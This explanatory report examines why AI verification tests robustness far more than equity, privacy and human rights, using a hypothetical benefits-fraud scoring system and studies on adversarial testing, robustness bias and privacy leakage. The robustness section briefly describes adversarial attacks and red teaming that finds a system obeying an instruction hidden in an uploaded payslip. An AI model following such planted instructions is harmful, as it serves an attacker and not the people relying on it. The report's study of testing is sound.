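# Why AI verification tests robustness more than equity, privacy and human rights

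## What AI verification checks and what makes a requirement normative

Verifying an artificial intelligence (AI) system means checking, with evidence, that it meets stated requirements. Developers verify their own systems before release, and customers, auditors and officially designated assessment bodies may check them again. The requirements can concern almost anything, including how often the system gives a right answer, whether an attacker can fool it, and whether it makes more mistakes about women than about men. Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing as intended under noise, changed conditions or attack. A common complaint is that current practice produces plenty of evidence on robustness and much less on equity, privacy and human rights.

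### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks that the requirements, and the system built to them, suit the real purpose and the people affected. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example of each. A software firm verifies its product by checking it against the client's written specification, and an organisation that buys the product validates it by checking that it meets the organisation's own needs. Validation therefore requires knowledge of the use, the setting and the user, whereas verification can be done from the specification alone.

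A system can pass verification and fail validation because the specification left something out. If the specification never mentions privacy, a verifier can confirm that the system meets every requirement without checking privacy at all. NIST's example of validation also concerns only the buyer's needs. The people affected by a decision are usually not the buyer, so validating against the buyer's needs alone can miss theirs.

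Usage varies. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020) uses the two words the other way round. NIST was still inviting comments on how to define them when it published a draft framework, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, in August 2026.

### The running example

In a hypothetical case, a public authority receives 10,000 applications for a benefit, 8,000 from people in group A and 2,000 from group B. The groups might differ in ethnicity, sex or disability. An AI system scores every applicant for suspected fraud and flags those above a cut-off. Investigators then look into each flagged applicant, and the authority delays payment until they finish.

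The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance describes nearly the same system and classes it as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The system is high-risk even though a human case handler decides whether the claim is fraudulent, because the flag itself exposes the applicant to scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal.

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets requirements for the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the organisation that develops it and places it on the market. The provider must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, use suitable data, mitigate bias, document the system and make human oversight possible. The system must also reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and the provider must test it before release. Most providers may assess their own compliance, as Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and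 colleagues (2026) explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, but an outside body must assess certain systems.

### From requirement to release

In a typical verification, someone writes a requirement, picks a metric, assembles test data, sets a pass mark, decides on release and then monitors the system in use. None of these steps works unless someone has defined beforehand what counts as passing. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examine the steps from picking a metric to setting a pass mark. They argue that the choices made there look purely statistical but also determine which errors matter and who bears the risk of them.

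The authority might begin with the requirement "the system shall detect fraud accurately". Nobody can test this as written, because it does not define an error or specify whether missing a fraudster is worse than delaying an honest person's payment.

**Metric.** Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 applicants have committed fraud and that the authority is comparing three candidate systems.

| Candidate | Fraud cases caught (of 500) | Honest applicants delayed (of 9,500) | Accuracy | F1 score |
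|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 0 |
| Wide net | 450 | 450 | 95.0% | 0.64 |
| Narrow net | 250 | 28 | 97.2% | 0.64 |

Accuracy is the share of all applicants whom the system classifies correctly. By this measure, the system that casts a wide net does no better than one that flags nobody, because honest applicants far outnumber fraudsters. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make the same point about a skin-cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that never reported it could score about as well.

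The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged people who committed fraud) with recall (the share of fraud cases the system flags), using the formula 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The wide-net system has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.9. The narrow-net system has roughly the reverse, so the two tie on F1.

The two options affect applicants very differently. The wide net catches 200 more fraud cases and delays 422 more honest people. An authority that chooses it is treating one missed fraud case as at least as bad as about two wrongful delays, whether or not anyone has said so. No one can derive that ratio from the data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that even stating a ratio assumes the two harms can be weighed on a single scale, which is itself open to ethical dispute.

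**Test data.** The authority now needs cases on which to test the system. Suppose it uses 500 honest applicants, 400 from group A and 100 from group B, matching the proportions in the whole pool, and the system wrongly flags 5% of each group. This 5% is the false positive rate, the share of honest applicants whom the system flags. The usual 95% confidence interval is roughly 3% to 7% for group A and 1% to 9% for group B. The estimate for group B is less precise because fewer of its members were tested. Testing more people from group B would fix that but cost more, so someone has to decide in advance whether the extra precision is worth the cost. The problem is worse for smaller subgroups, such as disabled women in group B.

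The **pass mark** is the result the system must achieve before release, as distinct from the score at which it flags an applicant. If the authority compares the system with its human caseworkers, it has to choose between the average caseworker and the best one. It must also decide whether the system has to pass in both groups separately or only overall. The AI Act's rule on risk management (European Commission, *Article 9*) requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" but gives no figures for them. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) likewise leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement.

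Somebody compares the results with the pass mark and approves the release. Under Article 9, the remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who makes that judgement. Since most providers assess themselves, it will usually be the provider.

**Monitoring.** Benefit rules and methods of fraud change, so a result from the day of release becomes outdated. Article 9 therefore requires providers to evaluate risks that appear in data from actual use. Here too, the authority needs to set a threshold in advance, such as the rise in wrongful flags at which it will switch the system off. Without one, staff can watch the numbers get worse for months without anyone having to act.

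### Tests and controls

The steps above describe a test, an empirical trial of how a system behaves under set conditions. For example, the authority might rerun applications with misspelt addresses to see whether the scores change. Much verification instead uses controls, which are checks on process such as a document, a log or a duty to review. The authority would be checking a control if it confirmed that a written policy limits which databases the system may search.

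Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) used this distinction in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* to map the Act's requirements to methods of checking them. Five of their seven methods for robustness and safety are tests, including stress testing and red teaming, in which friendly testers attack the system. Tests account for two of the five methods for fairness, one of the nine for privacy and data governance (a check that the organisation encrypts its data), and none of the seven for human oversight. The mapping relies on a control to check whether a system's design respects fundamental rights. Buscemi and colleagues do not present their list as exhaustive, and another team could have drawn up a different one, so the counts give only a rough indication of the methods available and do not measure what assessors do in practice.

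A control is sometimes the right way to check a requirement. To find out whether an applicant consented to a particular use of her data, an assessor needs a record of the consent, which testing the model's behaviour would not produce. But controls are weaker evidence of how a system behaves. A signed fairness policy shows only that the policy exists, and the system may still flag group B at twice the rate of group A.

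### Equity, privacy and human rights

A requirement is normative when it sets out how an organisation ought to treat people, based on law, ethics or social norms. Equity, privacy and human rights all give rise to such requirements.

Equity means fair treatment and outcomes across groups, taking account of their different starting positions. Balanced predictions across demographic groups do not guarantee equity because, as NIST points out, a system that makes them may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities.

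Privacy covers the norms and practices that protect people from intrusion and observation and give them a say over what others learn about them. In the benefits case, privacy concerns which records go into the score, who sees the result and how long it stays on file.

Human rights are basic claims that every person holds, mainly against the state. Fundamental rights are the form these claims take in a particular legal system, and the EU sets them out mainly in its Charter of Fundamental Rights. For decisions about public benefits, Recital 58 of the AI Act mentions social protection, non-discrimination, human dignity and an effective remedy.

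Equity, privacy and human rights overlap, since non-discrimination and privacy are themselves rights, but they require different evidence. Assessing equity means comparing groups, so an assessor needs results for each group. Privacy concerns flows of information, and a system with identical error rates across groups can still leak everybody's bank records. A right is a claim that a single person can enforce. An applicant who cannot pay the rent because a system wrongly flagged her may be entitled to an explanation and a remedy, even if the system's average error rate is low.

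### The normative gap

The normative gap consists of the normative requirements that apply to a system but for which its verification provides no evidence. For example, the authority's file may hold an accuracy score, a stress test and a certificate of encryption. If the law also forbids discrimination and guarantees a remedy, those two requirements fall in the gap, because nothing in the file bears on either. An untested requirement may still fall outside the gap, because a control or interviews with applicants may supply the evidence.

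Some requirements go unverified because they never reach the specification. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, reviewed 159 studies and reported that development teams either omit requirements for responsible AI or mostly state them as high-level project objectives. Other requirements go unverified because evaluators cannot turn them into testable criteria. NIST accepts this limit, and in its *Measure* guidance it tells organisations to document the risks and characteristics that they will not or cannot measure. An honest record of these would give an organisation a fair first list of the normative requirements it does not verify.

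### Value choices in robustness

Robustness also depends on value choices. NIST defines it as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances", and someone has to choose the circumstances and decide how large a drop in performance is tolerable. NIST also asks that a system minimise potential harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. It notes that some failures do more harm than others, so a tester who follows this advice has to rank harms.

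In the benefits system, the same test result can be evidence about both robustness and equity. Suppose a tester varies the spelling of applicants' names and finds that 3% of the scores change, which is a robustness result. If most names in group B come from another alphabet and clerks spell them in several ways, nearly all of the instability may fall on group B, making the result evidence about equity as well.

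A dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service, concerned such a choice. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) compared photographs of members of Congress with a set of public arrest photographs and got false matches, a disproportionate 40% of which were of people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold, the level of certainty at which the system reports a match, lower than the company recommended for such a high-risk task. Dobbe and colleagues argue that both sides may have wanted a robust system, but that it remained unclear whose criteria should set the conditions for robustness or which authority was qualified to ensure them.

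Technical and normative requirements therefore differ in degree, depending on how much people still disagree about once a requirement is written down. More measurement could have established how often Rekognition mismatched faces at every threshold, but not how many mismatches the people being scanned should have to accept.

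## What robustness testing does and what its results show

A robustness test changes a system's inputs or surroundings and checks whether its behaviour stays within a set limit. The result holds only for the kind of change tested. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, drew up requirements for robustness audits from 74 studies and put them to 128 practitioners. They treat robustness as specific to a condition. For example, an image classifier that keeps its accuracy under random noise may still fail in fog. Others can therefore check a claim that a system is robust only if the claim specifies the condition.

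### The main tests

The simplest test is to make a small change that should not matter, such as adding a stray space to an address, and compare the system's output before and after. Repeating this for all 10,000 applications gives the flip rate, which is the share of applicants whose flag appears or disappears.

An adversarial test searches for the most damaging change to an input. In a common method, projected gradient descent, the tester calculates how to adjust each part of the input to most increase the model's error, makes a small change in that direction, brings the result back within the permitted distance if necessary, and repeats. An altered photograph can look unchanged to a person and still get the wrong label. A fraudster could try something similar on the authority by resubmitting a claim with slightly different figures until the score drops below the cut-off.

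Tests on shifted data use unaltered records from a different population. The authority might test a system it trained on 2023 claims with claims from 2026, or with claims from a region with more seasonal work. The tester has no earlier output to compare the results with, so they have to know which applicants actually committed fraud.

In a stress test, the tester makes a change more severe in steps until performance breaks down. The result is a curve that shows the breaking point, which is more informative than a single score.

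Calibration checks compare the probabilities a system predicts with how often the outcomes occur. If it gives each of 1,000 applicants a 20% chance of having committed fraud, about 200 of them should turn out to have done so. Calibration is a separate property from robustness, but testers often check them together because a model can keep assigning high probabilities to its predictions after the data have shifted and its accuracy has fallen.

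Red teaming is the least scripted form of robustness testing. The attackers, who may be people or other AI models, look for failures that nobody listed in advance, such as the system following an instruction hidden in an uploaded payslip. They may find few failures because the system is robust or because the red team is weak.

### Local robustness and the certified radius

Small-change tests and adversarial tests both look for violations of a property that researchers call local robustness. A system *f* is locally robust at an input *x*, within a distance ε, if

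f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

In words, every input within distance ε of *x* gets the same output as *x*. The tester chooses ε and how to measure distance. In one experiment in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) let each colour value in a photograph change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

The formula does not require the system's answer to be correct. Song and colleagues use a stricter condition, calling an input "secure" only if the system classifies it both correctly and consistently throughout the permitted range.

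An attack can disprove local robustness but cannot prove it. If an attacker finds an altered input at distance 0.3 from *x* that gets a different output, the decision boundary, where the output switches, is at most 0.3 from *x*. If the attacker finds nothing, a better attacker still might. A certified radius is a distance from *x* within which no attacker can change the output, so it guarantees local robustness up to that distance.

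Randomised smoothing can calculate such a radius even for large neural networks, as *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) explains. The tester makes many copies of *x*, adds random noise to each, and runs them through *f*. A new, "smoothed" classifier returns the most common answer. If that answer leads by a wide margin, moving *x* slightly cannot change the result. With two possible answers and normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where *p* is the most common answer's share and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. If σ is 0.5, the radius is about 0.64 when *p* is 90% and zero when *p* is 50%.

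The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original one, and applies to a single input, so a tester has to repeat the calculation for each applicant. It holds with high probability rather than certainty because the tester estimates *p* from a sample. It also covers only changes that are small by the chosen measure of distance, which may not include respelling a name.

A certificate also does not show that the answer is correct. The candidate system that flags nobody gives every applicant the same output, so its certified radius is unlimited. It is also 95% accurate on the authority's applicants.

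### What a test suite for language models measures

The distance between two inputs is harder to define for text than for images, so testers of language models usually work from a list of changes that preserve meaning. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied such a list to eight widely used benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. It added typos, extra spaces, quotation marks, blank lines, personas or emotional phrases to the questions, or paraphrased them, and then checked whether each model still gave the benchmark's official answer.

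Average performance fell by as much as about 21%. On the six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst word-level change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 percentage points and GPT-5's by an average of 9.3, although GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with more. A single type of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. A buyer who picks the top model from a leaderboard based on unaltered text may therefore pick the wrong one for users who make typing errors.

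Romanou and colleagues also separate hard questions from fragile answers. They score each answer as 1 or 0 and split the total variance into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

A question adds nothing to the second term if a model gets every version right, and adds the maximum, 0.25, if it gets half of them right. Brittleness, the second term's share of the total, was more than a quarter for the commercial models and roughly half for most of the open-weight ones. Each model answered each version only once, so some of that share may come from randomness in its answers.

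*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) stress-tests four models on 4,473 variants of 100 grade-school mathematics problems, grouped into seven families. Most families have five levels of severity, and a model's "collapse point" is the lowest level at which its accuracy drops below 80% of its starting accuracy. All four models collapsed when the problem came with conflicting instructions. They also did badly on questions with an impossible premise, working out an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility.

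### Why these tests are easy to automate

Every test needs an oracle, a rule or reference for judging whether an output is right. Robustness testers can usually get one without extra work. A small-change test uses the system's own output on the original input, and *Brittlebench* uses the answers that came with the benchmark. In both cases, a program can count the mismatches without anyone having to decide what people are owed.

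Robustness can be tested without knowing the correct answer. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) offers a statistical test of whether a change to the input shifts a model's outputs by more than their usual random variation. It works on any model that the auditor can query. Ready-made input changes are now available too. The software tool *perturber* (2026) supplies 68 of them in 11 families and leaves the running and scoring of models to other software. Testing can also take only a modest amount of computing time. Romanou and colleagues estimate that their runs on open-weight models took 300 hours of graphics-processor time in total, at 5 to 15 minutes a run, though formal verification and monitoring of live systems can take far more.

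Robustness testing still requires some judgement, because someone has to confirm that a change to a question doesn't change the right answer. Romanou and colleagues had a language model check samples of their altered questions, and three expert annotators checked the riskiest kinds. Of the altered questions, 99.8% kept the information needed to answer them. For a benefits system, this check requires legal knowledge. Rounding an income from €1,204 to €1,200 is usually harmless, but if the eligibility limit is €1,202, the decision should change.

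In six of the seven families of altered questions in Golsefid's study, the model should give the same answer as before, which a program can check by comparing numbers. In the seventh, the altered question has no answer and the model should decline it. Because the original answer could not serve as the standard there, Golsefid had to write a four-point scale for how well a response recognises the problem, and used a second language model to apply it. That scale is still fairly uncontroversial, whereas a tester who wants to know whether a benefits decision was fair has to settle much more before scoring can begin.

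### From "robust" to "acceptable"

Organisations rarely claim outright that a robust system is for that reason acceptable. The inference is easy to make, however, when a file contains a good robustness score and little else. Written out in full, it needs several premises:

1. The system's outputs stayed the same under the changes tested.
2. Those changes are typical of what the system will meet in use.
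3. The outputs were correct to begin with.
4. A system that is reliably correct treats people as they ought to be treated.
5. So the system is acceptable to use.

Suppose the authority reformats every address to a standard layout and rounds every income to the nearest €10, leaving out cases near a legal limit. If no flag changes in 10,000 trials, the authority has excellent evidence that these edits rarely change the flags of similar applicants. By a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), the true rate of changed flags is below 0.03%, at 95% confidence.

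There is weaker evidence that the changes are typical, because real applicants also leave fields blank, change jobs mid-month and send documents in other languages. Robustness researchers can fix this with more testing, which they are good at.

More testing of the same kind cannot show that the outputs were correct, because it only compares the system's outputs with each other. The system's flags did not change when the addresses were tidied, so if it wrongly flagged group B at twice the rate of group A before, it still does. Labelled answers help only as far as the labels are reliable. The authority's labels come from past investigations, and if investigators looked harder at group B, they will have found a larger share of its fraud than of group A's.

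Even if the labels were perfect, a system could be reliably correct, with a flip rate of zero, and still treat people improperly. It might catch fraud by searching medical records that the authority has no right to use, or correctly flag a man for fraud and leave him no way to contest the decision.

Serious instability is a good reason to reject a system, because an authority could never justify to an applicant a delay caused by a stray space in her address. Passing a robustness test removes that objection but no others. Stability can even make an unfair system harder to live with. An applicant wrongly flagged by an erratic system might get through by applying again, whereas a stable one will flag her every time.

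### Individual fairness as a robustness condition

One definition of fairness has almost the same form as local robustness. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues (2022), in *Software Fairness*, write it as

|f(a) − f(a′)| ≤ τ for any two similar people *a* and *a′*

where τ is the largest difference in output that the tester will accept.

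Local robustness and individual fairness define "similar" differently. Local robustness treats two inputs as similar when their recorded data are close together, while individual fairness treats two people as similar when they are alike in the respects that matter to the decision. A salaried applicant and one who earns the same income from three jobs have very different records, yet the benefit rules may treat them as equals. Two other applicants may have records that differ only in the number of dependent children, which may entitle one of them to more money. Somebody has to decide which differences count, because the data do not show this.

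Once somebody has decided what fairness requires, robustness testing tools work well. The authority can switch the recorded sex on each application, rerun it and count how many flags change. In their survey of 164 publications, Soremekun and colleagues found that altering inputs in this way was among the most used techniques in software engineering research on fairness. They found much less work on how to specify fairness requirements.

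The test misses some problems. Changing the ethnicity field leaves the postcode unchanged, and the postcode can reveal the same information. A system that flags everyone would also pass.

### Robustness that differs between groups

A system can also be more robust for some people than for others. Nanda and colleagues call this robustness bias and illustrate it with a hypothetical classifier that is 100% accurate. An attacker who can alter each input by up to a fixed amount can cause errors in 70% of the cases in one subgroup but only 30% in the other. Comparing error rates on unaltered data would not reveal this difference.

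To measure the bias, they calculated the share of a group's correctly classified members that lie further than a distance τ from the decision boundary. The bias is the gap between that share and the one for everyone else. They trained five common types of neural network on image datasets and estimated the distances with two attacks, which give upper bounds, and with randomised smoothing, which gives lower bounds.

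Splitting the datasets by class, sex and race gave 151 groupings, or 755 comparisons across the five networks. In 708 of these (94%), the two attacks identified the same side of the split as more fragile. In one set of face photographs, used to predict age, images labelled "black" tended to be less robust than the rest in every network. Nanda and colleagues stress that predicting age from a face is a flawed task, and used it only to show that the disparity exists. Their robustness estimates are also imperfect. In a simple model whose distances could be calculated exactly, the attacks correctly identified the direction of the bias in 83% of groupings, and smoothing did so in 67%.

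Later work found a similar pattern in language models. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways without changing the medical content, and had four models advise whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinician or receive a resource such as a lab test. Several changes imitated how particular patients write, such as extra spaces and typos to represent limited English or little experience with technology. With extra spaces added, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

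Overall accuracy on these written cases barely changed, which masked an increase in wrongful advice to seek less care. The pattern was not uniform. Advice on home management was often less stable for men, although women were still more often wrongly told to look after themselves. Gourabathina and colleagues used a language model to make some of the changes and to classify the replies, and they had clinicians' answers for only some of the cases. They present the disparities as a sign of general brittleness and do not predict that a given change will always harm the same group.

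The researchers later found that the same changes do not affect the accuracy of human clinicians, according to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*. But *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which compares clinicians with models, reports that reformatting a case, for instance as a machine-written summary, shifted the clinicians' decisions but not the models'.

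Correcting unfairness can make a system less robust. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) contains a mathematical argument that forcing a classifier to perform more equally across groups can move its decision boundary closer to the average person's data. Smaller changes to that data can then flip a result, so an authority that adjusts its system for fairness should rerun the robustness tests.

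### Robust training and privacy leakage

The standard defence against adversarial inputs is adversarial training, in which developers generate such inputs during training and teach the model to resist them. Song and colleagues tested whether this makes a model leak more about the people or things in its training data. They used membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training set. The attacker sees an equal mix of training and new records, so blind guessing is right half the time. The results below are for a classifier of small colour photographs.

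| Training | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy on new images under attack | Correct membership guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 46.6% | 75.7% |

The attacker's advantage over guessing grew about 3.5 times. Song and colleagues tested six defences and found that all of them could increase the leakage. They argue that robust training makes the model's answers steady especially around the training examples. The adversarially trained model withstood attack on 96% of its training images but on fewer than half of the new ones, and that gap helps reveal which images were used in training.

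*Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) finds that the size of the effect depends on how large a change the model learns to resist and how much training data it has. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) attributes much of the extra leakage to records that ordinary training would not have memorised. The risk barely rose for records that were already at high risk.

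Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, extended the link to a different attack, in which someone with full access to a face-recognition model tries to reconstruct recognisable faces from it. The three defences they examined gained privacy almost exactly in proportion to the robustness they lost (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). To test whether the link was causal, they reversed adversarial training so that a model learned fragile features, and the share of successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%. Memorisation does not seem to drive this attack, since models that had memorised their training images under random labels resisted it. Membership inference and reconstruction may therefore exploit different weaknesses.

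Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) applied the same formula to a wider set of 13 models in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, and the fit at first dropped to 0.32. Much of the drop came from weak attacks and from the software that judged whether a reconstructed face was recognisable. When they adapted the attacks to each defence and used different software to judge the faces, the fit rose to 0.74. For one adversarially trained model, the original software recognised 43% of the reconstructed faces and the new software recognised 90% of the same images.

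These experiments all used image classifiers, so they do not show how large the effect would be in a system that scores benefit claims. The authority still has reason to repeat its privacy tests after hardening the system against fraudsters, because the earlier results may understate how much the new version leaks. Smith and colleagues leave open whether any practical defence can reduce reconstruction without giving up robustness.

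## How far existing tests cover equity, privacy and human rights

An organisation that wants to know whether anyone has tested an AI model for bias or leakage usually starts with the developer's release report. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reviews 186 such reports for evaluations of seven kinds of social impact. The reports cover foundation models, the general-purpose models that other organisations build products on. The paper also reviews 248 later sources, mostly papers and leaderboards by outsiders, for the same kinds of evaluation.

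Two of the seven categories concern equity: bias (such as harmful stereotypes) and disparate performance (such as lower accuracy in some languages). A third covers privacy, but none is devoted to human rights. The other four are sensitive content (such as hate speech), environmental impact, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

Annotators scored each source from 0 to 3 on each kind of impact. A source scored 0 if it contained nothing on the subject, 1 if it contained only a vague statement such as "We check for X", 2 if it contained a concrete result, such as a benchmark score, with little about the method, and 3 if it contained enough detail for a reader to understand or repeat the evaluation. Two annotators independently scored the same 390 items and agreed exactly on 85% of them. The scores measure only disclosure, so a badly designed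 bias test can score 3 if its developer describes it fully.

### What developers publish at release

The table shows the results for the 186 release reports, along with the number of evaluations by outside parties. The average scores are Reuel and colleagues' sector averages, weighted by the number of models in each sector.

| Kind of impact | Release reports with nothing on it | Average score at release | Outside evaluations |
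|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50.0% | 0.92 | 1,388 |
| Disparate performance | 65.1% | 0.72 | 386 |
| Bias | 67.2% | 0.70 | 465 |
| Environmental cost | 58.6% | 0.66 | 154 |
| Financial cost | 53.8% | 0.54 | 164 |
| Privacy | 82.8% | 0.28 | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | 91.9% | 0.12 | 0 |

Only 32 of the 186 reports contain anything on privacy. Those 32 average about 1.6, between a vague assurance and a bare result, whereas the 61 reports that cover bias average about 2.1. If the benefits authority built its fraud system on one of these models, there would be roughly a one-in-six chance that the release report contained anything on privacy. If the report had nothing, the authority would have to run its own leakage tests or find somebody else's.

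Scores vary considerably by developer. Google's reports averaged 1.27 on privacy, OpenAI's 0.47 and Anthropic's 0.11, and none of Mistral's 11 reports covered it. On bias, Google's averaged 2.0, OpenAI's 1.47, Anthropic's 1.22 and Mistral's 0.27.

### Developers compared with outside evaluators

Reuel and colleagues report an average of 0.77 for developers' own evaluations and 2.64 for outside evaluations. The first figure looks too high because it equals their average for academic developers, who released only 8 of the 186 models. Their averages for the other sectors are 0.56 for both companies and non-profits and 0.36 for government bodies, so the overall average for developers' own evaluations works out at about 0.56.

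The 0.77 figure probably also includes evaluations that developers published after release, which make up 13% of the developers' total and tend to be more thorough. For the figures to be consistent, these evaluations would have to average a little over 2, which is plausible.

The 2.64 is harder to compare with either number because it covers only evaluations that exist. A developer whose report omits privacy gets a zero for it, while an outside researcher who never looks at privacy gets no score. Leaving the zeros out of the release reports' average raises it from 0.56 to about 1.7, which is much closer to 2.64 but still well below it. Some of the remaining difference may come from the researchers' decision to accept only peer-reviewed outside papers, since peer reviewers expect authors to describe their methods.

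Outside researchers add a lot of evidence on equity, with 851 evaluations of bias or disparate performance. They add much less on privacy, which makes up 6% of their evaluations, compared with 51% for sensitive content. Anthropic's models, for example, had 101 outside evaluations of sensitive content and six of privacy. Outside researchers also concentrate on well-known models, especially American ones, followed by Chinese ones, so a buyer of a less popular model may find nothing from either source.

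### Whether reporting is declining

The average score of release reports fell to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest for any quarter with more than one model. None of the 22 reports from that quarter had anything on privacy. In the third quarter the average rose to 0.66, with privacy at 0.64 and bias at 1.09.

Neither movement is strong evidence of a trend. The third quarter had only 11 models, so two reports averaging 2 could raise the average to 0.66 even if the other nine averaged 0.36. The mix of developers also changes from quarter to quarter.

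Comparing a developer's reporting over time avoids that second problem. Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT, LLaMA 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Their searches ended in October 2025, so the figures do not cover models released since.

### Fairness in benchmarks for AI agents

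AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Many developers and buyers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) examined whether such benchmarks provide the information a public body needs. They gathered more than 1,300 papers through a keyword search and used a language model to label them. Only 1.9% of the papers reported a measure of fairness, 20.7% reported what the agent cost to run, 77.6% reported neither, and a single paper reported both.

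Fairness is the least reliable of the five labels the team checked by hand. Two researchers labelled each of 54 papers, and the team measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement. The alpha for fairness was 47.8%, below the conventional minimum of 60%, so people who had discussed the definition beforehand still often disagreed about whether a paper measured fairness. The language model agreed better with the human labels, at 78.5%, but the team seems to have checked it only against papers on which both people had agreed.

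Even if the labelling missed as many fairness papers as it found, the true share would still be under 4%. The definition of fairness was broad. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of MAPS, a benchmark that compares agents' performance in 11 languages, and they did not assess whether a paper's measure suited the legal or ethical context.

Most of the papers that measure fairness focus almost entirely on it, and only two include it in a benchmark with another main purpose. A team that picks an agent for its skill at office work will therefore seldom see a fairness result next to the skill score. The team has to find a separate fairness test, which may not cover the same agent or task.

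Few of the benchmarks resemble a public authority's work. Eight tested a series of linked steps in tasks specific to the public sector. These covered judicial administration, climate finance, logistics and security, so none measured how an agent handles benefit claims.

Rystrøm and colleagues considered adding robustness to their criteria but dropped it because papers defined it in too many different ways. Their 1.9% figure shows that agent benchmarks rarely measure fairness, but without a comparable figure for robustness, it doesn't show that they measure robustness more often.

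### Which rights providers consider

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) report *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) looks more closely at systems that decide on people's claims than studies of foundation models or benchmarks do. FRA interviewed providers and users of high-risk AI, as well as experts, in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits.

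FRA (2025) reports that many people in the field do not know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically. Providers were generally aware of risks to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination, but many did not consider other rights. For example, providers of systems that assess children's reading often did not examine the effect on the right to education.

A check for discrimination would not necessarily reveal that effect. If a reading system underrates boys and girls equally, a comparison between the sexes will show no difference, even though a school may hold back children who can read well. In the benefits case, a provider could similarly overlook rights such as social protection and an effective remedy.

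FRA's findings come from interviews, so they cannot show what share of European providers overlook these rights. Awareness of a risk also does not guarantee testing. A provider may know that its system poses a privacy risk and never measure the leakage, and the release reports for foundation models suggest that this is common.

Many providers told FRA that they relied on human oversight to reduce the risks. FRA warns that the people overseeing a system may trust its outputs too much or fail to spot its mistakes. An assessor could test whether this happens in a particular office, but the available lists of methods do not always include such a test.

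### Tests and controls under the AI Act

The AI Act mapping by Buscemi and colleagues is one such list. The table counts the mapping's tests and controls for its seven requirements, which come from the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI.

| Requirement | Tests | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | 5 | 2 |
| Fairness | 2 | 3 |
| Transparency | 2 | 6 |
| Privacy and data governance | 1 | 8 |
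| Societal and environmental well-being | 1 | 2 |
| Human oversight | 0 | 7 |
| Accountability | 0 | 5 |

The mapping also covers quality management, risk management, documentation and record-keeping, which add 2 tests and 20 controls. Overall, robustness accounts for 7 of the 66 methods but 5 of the 13 tests.

One human oversight control is to confirm that an operator can take over from the system at any time. The authority could pass this check even if its caseworkers had never overruled a flag. To test oversight, an assessor might slip some wrongly flagged applications into the caseworkers' pile and count how many they correct.

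The two fairness tests bear directly on equity. They check for groups that are missing or scarce in the data and compare the system's results across protected groups. The only test under societal and environmental well-being measures energy use. Under accountability, the check on whether people can contest a decision is a control, like the one for fundamental rights.

The encryption check is the only privacy test in the mapping, but others exist. Song and colleagues, for example, were already using membership inference in 2019 to measure leakage from a trained model. Buscemi and colleagues took their privacy methods from EU data protection law and an auditors' manual, both of which deal largely with how organisations handle data.

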